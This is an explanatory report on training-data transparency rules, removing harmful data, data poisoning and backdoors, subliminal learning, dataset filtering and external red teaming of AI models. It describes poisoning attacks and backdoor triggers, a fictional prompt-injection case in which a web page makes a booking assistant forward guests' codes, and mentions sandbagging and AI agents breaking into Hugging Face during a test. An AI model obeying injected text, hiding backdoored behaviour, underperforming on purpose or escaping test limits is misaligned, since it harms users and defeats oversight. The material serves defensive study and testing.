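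Small differences between grades also mean little. Phi-4's six published section scores for usefulness average about 30%, but the overall score is 24.54%, and the paper's description of the averaging does not explain the gap.

### What a reader can learn from Apertus and Phi-4

The Swiss AI Initiative's summary covers four Apertus models in one PDF that closely follows the template. Blankvoort and colleagues gave it full marks for transparency in all six sections on data sources and data processing, and took off a few points for superfluous material elsewhere. The developers filled in every field and marked those that did not apply, which helps readers because a blank could mean either that the developer used no such data or that it preferred not to say. Readers can follow the links to the public datasets and search them for their own books or addresses.

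Microsoft's document for Phi-4 is called "Data Summary". Where Microsoft should say whether it trained on public data, the file has the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question. The file omits the section on user data. It includes the model's name and some general facts about it, but not which datasets or websites Microsoft used, or whether it trained on anyone's conversations. The graders gave the file 0% for transparency on both scraped data and user data.

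Phi-4 is a slightly unfair example because Microsoft released it in December 2024, so its summary is not due until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues were also unsure whether Microsoft meant the file as its legal summary. Microsoft's summaries for several newer models got a C+ and a C.

### California's law and the Transparency Index

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. This applies to systems released since January 2022. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets and say whether the developer bought or licensed any, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

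AB 2013 doesn't provide a template, require a list of domains or specify which datasets developers must name, so developers can be vaguer than under the EU rules. The law also sets no penalty of its own. But it requires broader disclosure about data processing. Developers must state whether they cleaned or modified the datasets and why, whereas the EU template covers mainly copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

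The voluntary Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators that range from training data to the effects of a model after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, but the AI Accountability Lab could find no EU summary for four of IBM's Granite models.

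### The dispute over secrecy

Developers' main argument for short summaries is that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI took this argument to court in December 2025, when it sued California to block AB 2013. The EU template already protects much of this information by letting a provider withhold the proportions of its data mix, its licensors, its smaller datasets and the details of its filters. The provider mainly has to disclose the names of big public datasets and a long list of websites. A rival could learn something from that list, but much less than from the proportions.

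Some developers say that summarizing their training data is too difficult, citing "technical complexity" and an inability to trace every source precisely, according to Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues reply that if small research teams can produce a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This seems right about the effort involved, especially since the template does not require every source. It is a weaker answer to concerns about secrecy, because a project like Apertus chose openly available data from the start and has little to keep secret.

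The risk of lawsuits probably matters more than developers admit. Génération-NT argues that disclosure would expose OpenAI and its competitors to many copyright claims. That is a weak defence of publishing a summary with little detail, because under the AI Act's recitals, one purpose of the summary is to help people enforce their rights.

OpenAI also cited safety as a reason to withhold details of GPT-4's training data, and one version of this argument has some merit. An attacker who knows which sites a developer crawls knows where to plant text for the next model to learn from. The largest sites are easy to guess without a list, but a list of 40,000 domains may include abandoned ones that anyone can buy.

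Other critics think the summaries would be inadequate even if every developer filled them in properly. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. For example, a list of websites does not show why a developer kept one forum and dropped another.

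### What a safety reviewer can use

The summaries mainly serve people with copyright and privacy claims. The European Commission also mentions researchers, competition, and companies that want to check how diverse a model's data is before they build on it. It discusses harmful outputs mostly in connection with illegal content. A person reviewing a model's safety can still get some help from the following fields:

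- **Model dependencies and synthetic data.** If the model derives from another model, or learned from another model's outputs, it may share that model's flaws. The reviewer can look up known jailbreaks for the earlier model and try them.
- **Latest collection date.** If a safety test was public before that date, the model may have seen the questions in training, and its score may be too good.
- **Languages.** The reviewer can pay more attention to languages that the developer supports but barely mentions in its description of the data.
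- **User data.** If the developer trained on conversations, the reviewer should test whether the model repeats other people's private messages.
- **Public datasets.** The reviewer can search the named datasets for dangerous or private material, though the developer may have filtered it out before training.

The fields on licences and copyright opt-outs help little for this purpose. The size bands are too wide to be useful, since the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The thresholds can also hide the data that matters most for safety, because a model can learn something dangerous from a small dataset that falls far below 3% of the total.

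Field 3.2, on removing illegal content, looks the most relevant. The Commission gives child sexual abuse material and terrorist content as examples, and a provider has to describe its measures only in general terms. A reviewer could learn that a developer uses keyword lists and a classifier, but not how much illegal content they miss. The field also excludes most material that is dangerous but lawful. A journal article on how to grow a deadly virus is usually legal to publish, so a provider can complete the field without saying whether it removed such articles from the training data.

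## Using data records to keep harmful material out of training

Outsiders can learn little about dangerous training data from a public summary, but the developer's engineers have the full record. They can use it to check each source before using it in training and, when a model misbehaves, to trace the behaviour back to the data. They can then remove that data from every dataset that contains it and decide whether to retrain the model.

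Suppose the hotel-booking assistant writes nonsense whenever a web page mentions a certain tour operator in Porto. The engineers search the training text for the operator's name and find 30 strange pages. According to the record, all 30 came from one travel site, which also supplied pages to two other datasets, so the engineers can remove the site from all three datasets.

Searching for a name works only if the harmful text contains it. Researchers are developing methods that estimate how much each piece of training text contributed to a behaviour. *Bergson* (2026) describes a test on a model that had seen very little dangerous biology. The researchers trained it further on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and scored each token's contribution to its answers. Filtering tokens by these scores raised the model's loss, a measure of error, by 0.062 on biology questions, compared with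 0.003 when they filtered random tokens. The method found the text that contributed to the model's biology answers, but 130 million tokens is tiny compared with a pre-training corpus.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion images, with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. In September 2023, a researcher who had seen worrying keywords in a public dataset tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse.

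Thiel's team used hashing to search for known child sexual abuse images. Hashes for this purpose usually change little when somebody resizes a picture, unlike the cryptographic hashes that verify files. The team worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities, and reported the original links to the police, according to Fortune (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The true number is probably higher, since the team checked only a subset of the files, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) points out.

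LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the list, had claimed to use "rigorous filters to detect and remove illegal content". In December 2023 it withdrew LAION-5B and another dataset, LAION-400M. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that LAION put LAION-5B back online the following year with thousands of links removed.

This investigation was possible because outsiders could search the public list without LAION's help. The police could then use the web addresses to locate the images, and LAION could use them to identify what to delete. If a closed developer had the same images in its training data, nobody outside the company could have run this search.

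But a web address does not show whether a picture is legal, so somebody has to check the picture itself. LAION's filters missed at least a thousand illegal images. Thiel told Fortune he had the impression that AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures had built the dataset. The clean-up did not affect copies that developers had already downloaded or models they had already trained.

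### How few documents an attacker needs

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants material for a model to learn from. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase the attacker has chosen. Nobody has suggested that the images in LAION-5B were planted as an attack.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Even a small percentage of a large model's training data is an impractical amount of text, so poisoning seemed to get harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

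The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, placing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. Training on these documents made the models write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the standard amount of data, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

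The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The results were similar when the team poisoned fine-tuning data, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

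Gibberish output is fairly harmless, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that more dangerous backdoors can survive clean post-training, more often in larger models, and that tests on ordinary inputs do not detect them.

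### China's sampling rules

China has set numerical limits on bad material in training data. An early version of these limits is in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The document followed an October 2023 draft and sets out how companies should assess a service before they file it with the authorities. A national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025.

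| Check | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Source, before collection | Do not collect if over 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same |
| Source, after collection | Do not train on it if over 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same |
| Sample checked by people | At least 4,000 items from the whole corpus; at least 96% must be clean | At least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video); at least 96% |
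| Sample checked by software | At least 10% of the corpus; at least 98% must be clean | At least 10% of each type; at least 98% |
| Records of self-collected data | Required; no sample size | Check at least 1,000 items for details such as date and source, and 100 of them for owners' objections |

The 2025 standard keeps the 5% limit in its main text but puts the sample sizes in an appendix of reference methods. Neither document sets a sample size for judging a single source, so a company could apparently approve a site after looking at ten pages.

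The rules on records are stricter than those on content. Assessors examine at least 10% of a company's open-source datasets and 10% of its data purchases, and the company fails this check if even one licence or contract in the sample is missing. If a vendor can't provide commitments and supporting material on the data's source, quality and safety, the company must not use the data. A company that downloads files from a list of links, as LAION-5B's users did, counts as having collected them itself and must keep collection records.

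In both documents, "clean" data is data that avoids 31 listed risks, including privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement, and content that harms the national image or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a companion draft standard on training data explicitly treats censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. The list doesn't include dangerous scientific knowledge, so a corpus full of virology papers could pass the 2024 document's sampling test, even though that document tells providers to watch for the use of AI to create biological weapons.

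### What a sample can find

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure common problems but much too small to find a poisoning attack. If 4% of a corpus is bad, the sample will usually give an estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of that figure.

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a corpus of 10 million, so the contaminated share *f* is 0.000025. A random sample of *n* documents is entirely clean with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so it includes at least one planted document with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a sample of 4,000 documents, that probability is about 9.5%.

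The second row below uses the 260 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest models and assumes 1,000 tokens per document. The third row uses the size of LAION-5B and counts all the suspected images.

| Corpus | Bad items | Chance that 4,000 random items include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million documents | 250 | 9.5% | 120,000 |
| 260 million documents | 250 | 0.4% | 3.1 million |
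| 5 billion images | 3,226 | 0.3% | 4.6 million |

These figures depend on the checker recognising any bad item in the sample. Even then, the corpus would pass the Chinese test, which allows up to 160 bad items in 4,000. The software check would sample about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents in the corpus of 10 million, but the software might not recognise them, and the corpus could still pass with 20,000 flagged items.

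The provenance record can show reviewers where to look. Suppose the 10 million documents come from 10,000 sites with 1,000 pages each, and all 250 poisoned pages are on one site. The record might narrow the search to 200 sites that nobody has used before or that have recently changed owner. Reading 20 pages from each takes the same 4,000 samples. If the poisoned site is among the 200, the chance of finding at least one poisoned page is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. Engineers can then search the rest of that site and find the other poisoned pages.

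An attacker can avoid this by spreading the pages over many sites or by using a widely trusted site. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Collection dates may help here, because the developer can compare its copy of Wikipedia with a later version, after editors have had time to undo the changes.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

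If reviewers can't read the whole corpus, software has to filter it. The best-documented test of such filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would be harder to make dangerous in this way.

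Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. About 91.6% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The second stage runs a small classifier on the remaining documents and removes those it flags. The team also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents.

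The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that never presents the options side by side.

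On this second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, while their scores in other subjects hardly changed. The team then tried to teach them the missing biology, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtering withstood this training more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards did. The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time, and point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

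Later results are mixed. *DETER* (2026) tested filtering in models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. When the researchers also trained the model against medical text during pre-training, catching up took 2.09 million tokens, which is still very little. *DETER* isn't directly comparable with the original experiment, because it measured how well smaller models predict medical text, and medicine is probably too broad a subject to remove completely. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the slow relearning in the original experiment may partly reflect how the model's internal values are arranged, and not only the missing information.

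### What filtering costs and where it stops working

Computing time is the smallest drawback of filtering, since the two-stage filter needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The loss of useful text matters more. In the last phase of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96%. If the classifier was right, nearly half of the documents the blocklist caught were harmless. A looser filter removes less useful text but misses more dangerous documents, which the model then learns from.

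*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. A long article with one dangerous paragraph could then stay in the corpus without that paragraph. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this method removed the unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities and worked better as models got larger.

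Filtering works fairly well for facts that appear in few documents, such as laboratory techniques, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

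The biggest limit of filtering is that a model can still look up the material removed from its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

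O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text with a search tool doesn't need the model. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can find twenty papers, work out which ones matter and explain them to a beginner. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the training data, then giving only trusted users access to a database with the missing material.

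Developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to judge their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several large developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none explained precisely what it had removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a little more specific. The model's developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training, and left filters for individual harms to future work.

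### When the data looks harmless

Every method so far depends on recognising bad text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a case where there may be nothing to recognise. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any answer with the wrong format or a reference to the trait, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. The researchers also passed on harmful tendencies this way, and got similar results using code and written reasoning instead of numbers.

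van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added politicians, actors and chess moves. One of their Qwen students named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. For some animals, including dogs and elephants, it went the wrong way. The team also trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so a filter of that type would have been useless.

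The effect may depend on how the developer trains the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they updated the whole model. It occurred only with LoRA, a technique that needs less computation because it trains only a small add-on, and usually only if the student saw the same standing instructions in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with matching instructions and 12.9% with none. Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their replication doesn't show whether the effect occurs without it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers can't check whether the original results on its models depended on LoRA.

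Existing defences mostly require the developer to know which trait to look for, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). The method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) might avoid this requirement, because it identifies the trait from changes in the student model's weights, without the training data.

A simpler precaution is to record the exact model that generated each synthetic dataset. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that researchers do not see the effect when teacher and student come from different original models. Engineers can therefore use the record to find cases where the two are related, and test the teacher for unwanted traits before using its data. They cannot do this if the record lists only "ChatGPT, version unspecified".

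### Whether to retrain

Deleting harmful data doesn't change models already trained on it, so the developer also has to decide whether to retrain the affected model, go back to a copy saved before it was trained on that data, or try to suppress the behaviour in post-training and leave the data out of the next model.

Going back to a saved copy of the model is attractive if the bad data entered late in training. *Deep Ignorance* used 50 billion of its 550 billion training tokens in the last phase, so a developer that found a bad source there would have to repeat only about 9% of the run. The developer would need the saved copy, the training software's internal state and a record of the order of the training data. Souly and colleagues could restart another group's model halfway through training because that group had published all three.

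If the bad documents are scattered at random, going back to a copy of the model saved before the first one avoids almost no retraining. With 250 of them, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run. The developer then has to choose between full retraining and a post-training fix, which may hide the behaviour without removing what the model learned. Such a fix may be good enough for a model on the developer's own servers, where the company can watch for failures and block them, but it is a poor choice for an open-weight model because users can undo it.

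Before paying to retrain a full model without the suspect data, engineers can train two small models, one with the data and one without. If both show the unwanted behavior, the cause lies elsewhere and full retraining would waste money. If neither does, the test is inconclusive, since some backdoors take hold more strongly in larger models.

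## Commissioning an external red team

A developer can commission an external red team to find out before release how a model behaves under attack, which its engineers may not know even after cleaning the training data thoroughly. Ahmad and colleagues divide OpenAI's practice into four steps. The company picks testers to suit its open questions about the model, decides which versions they will get, prepares interfaces and instructions, and turns their findings into evaluations. It also has to agree on pay, confidentiality and publication rights with the testers, and those terms largely determine whether outsiders have reason to trust the results.

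### The question and the threat model

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and to whom. Ahmad and colleagues suggest starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". For the invented hotel-booking assistant, the developer might ask whether the owner of a single web page can make the assistant send mail from a guest's account when the guest has only asked it to compare prices. The testers then know which version they need (one with a mailbox connected), whose role to play, and what counts as success. Asking only whether the assistant is safe would not give them this information.

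Microsoft's in-house red team also works from threat models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the team imitating real attacks on whole products, not only the models inside them. Testers who had only the assistant's model, without its browser and mailbox, could not find the flaw that lets a web page make the assistant send mail.

OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know which abilities they expect to improve. Outsiders may then look for problems only where the company already expects them, so OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions for exploratory work. Fixed instructions make results easier to compare between testers and model versions, but some flaws are hard to list in advance. For example, red teamers found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered.

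### The testers

The right mix of testers depends on the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. The company gave more weight to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

Domain experts can judge whether an answer in their field is correct and dangerous, though fewer people know enough to do this as models improve. Security specialists usually can't judge answers about virology, for example, but they are better at getting past defences. People from the groups a model may harm notice problems that both miss, such as a phrase that is insulting in only one dialect. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that finding many of the most serious failures requires languages, regional knowledge or specialist expertise that no single internal team has.

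Red teaming can hurt the testers, especially when the model's output insults a group they belong to. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental-health support. They also warn that testers often have research or business interests, and early access gives them a head start over competitors.

Experts can also assess a model without attacking its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel that tried biology scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which it uses to stress-test safeguards.

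### Early or late, with safeguards on or off

Ahmad and colleagues compare four points at which testers can get access:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | What the model can do, in time to influence post-training | Harder to use, less helpful, and unlike the product |
| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses; what post-training has added | Still safer or less safe than the product will be |
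| Before release, model and system safeguards | Whether filters and other defences around the model hold | May lack account monitoring and enforcement |
| After release | How the whole product holds up in use | Users already have it |

If testers start two months before release, the developer has time to change the training. If they start three days before, it can only adjust a classifier, switch off a feature or delay the launch. But early findings may be out of date by the launch. Suppose testers find 40 working prompt injections in March, and the April version resists 35 of them because of training the developer had already planned. Most of the testers' work has been wasted, and nobody has looked for flaws that the new training introduced. A developer that can afford it should give a small group early access with an open brief, then bring in a larger group to attack the version it intends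 to release.

Tests with safeguards off measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past every defence, while tests with safeguards on measure how hard those defences are to get past. Suppose testers complete 30 of 40 dangerous tasks with safeguards off and none with safeguards on. The defences held, but a successful jailbreak would be serious. If the testers complete none either way, the model probably lacks the ability, and the defences matter less. A developer that tests only with safeguards on can't tell these cases apart.

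Testing with safeguards off means giving outsiders a more dangerous model, so it requires tight security. The results also overstate the risk from ordinary use. OpenAI had outside specialists in cybersecurity and biosafety test models with safeguards on and off. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that the two companies relaxed some external safeguards when they tested each other's public models in 2025, because the safeguards would have interfered with the tests.

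Some assessors also need to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This reasoning may contain signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Testers can make thousands of automated attempts through a programming interface, and can use the ordinary product to see what users will see.

Some experiments are too big for outsiders to run. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to review the method and results instead of repeating the work. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A review costs much less than a second experiment, but the reviewers have to rely on the developer's data.

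### From an attack to a graded finding

Instructions to testers should cover the model's known abilities and limits, its safeguards, testing priorities, and how to record results. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a report commonly contains the prompts and outputs, a category, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. The fictional record below adds the model version, the number of attempts, and the developer's grade.

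| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Assistant forwards booking codes to a stranger after reading a hotel's web page |
| Version | Release candidate 3, mailbox connected, all safeguards on |
| Threat | Owner of one web page, against a guest comparing prices |
| Evidence | Copy of the page; full log of the assistant's actions |
| Success | 6 of 20 attempts; 0 of 20 with a confirmation box before sending |
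| Category | Prompt injection; privacy |
| Tester's grade | High: cheap to carry out, and the guest notices nothing |
| Developer's grade | High: breaks the rule against sending private data without permission |

The developer has to check whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, it must decide whether to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. Testers and developers sometimes disagree about what is acceptable, so the developer should record both the tester's severity grade and its own. Later readers can then see when a tester's "high" became the company's "low". The developer should also restrict access to these records, because a detailed report of a working jailbreak is useful to attackers.

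### Pay, confidentiality and the right to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, with money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. Pay widens the choice of testers, since few virologists can spend weeks testing a model without it. But an evaluator that relies on repeat contracts has a reason to keep its client happy, even if no single payment depends on a good result. An unpaid evaluator needs other funders, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who they should be.

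Testers of unreleased models normally sign confidentiality agreements. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published allow testers to use their work for non-commercial research if the company approves each publication in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that is not public by the proposed publication date. If a red team found a flaw in a version that OpenAI never released, the company could keep the finding confidential, even if the released model had the same flaw. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators have published reports after such a review.

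In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

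Giving the developer a right to approve what is published damages trust most, because readers can't tell whether bad results were suppressed. Redaction is a reasonable compromise if the evaluator can state publicly that something is missing and how much it matters. Even then, evaluators may hold back. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and said OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had influenced what they wrote, edited and redacted.

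Evaluators have their own reasons to delay publication. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the non-profit Transluce warns developers in advance about security vulnerabilities that have a feasible fix, including universal jailbreaks. Transluce puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, and says the policy should also preserve its own freedom to publish.

### The outside bodies

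**Government institutes.** OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute also measures how long it takes to jailbreak a model. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with the US government to develop methods and datasets for adversarial testing. Because such agreements are voluntary, the institutes need developers' cooperation, even though they don't rely on them for business.

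**Non-profit and commercial evaluators.** In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside groups it works with to check key risks. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. Larger commercial firms can supply more staff, but they may sell other services to the developer they are assessing.

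**University teams.** In July 2026 Microsoft launched its External Red Team Alliance, which has given money to 18 university labs on six continents. A group at New York University received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). If every lab got the same, the total would be $450,000. The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs don't have to test any Microsoft product. The alliance is also building a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's red-teaming work directly, which is closer to a commissioned red team.

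### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but their own employees may do it. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model as well. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, which is plausible while the field is so small.

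Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access". Anthropic described access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and talk to staff. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for such work, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

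Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The open letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

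OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November 2026. The table combines that announcement with the assessors' accounts and press reports.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI approves which employees they may talk to |
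| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, on monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no fee; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs by analysing the model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be public |

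This is deeper access than most outside testers get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. It is still much less than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four firms seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

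OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But employees may hesitate to talk to assessors. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

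The publication terms are better than giving OpenAI a right of approval. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee told Apollo, and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can't publish it but can report the refusal. The restriction on Transluce is more worrying, because the public would not hear of a serious problem it found in a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will still go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company.

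### "Security theater" and other criticisms

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed research papers and recent industry cases in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. A company could truthfully announce that 100 experts had attacked its new model even if it had fixed none of the problems they found.

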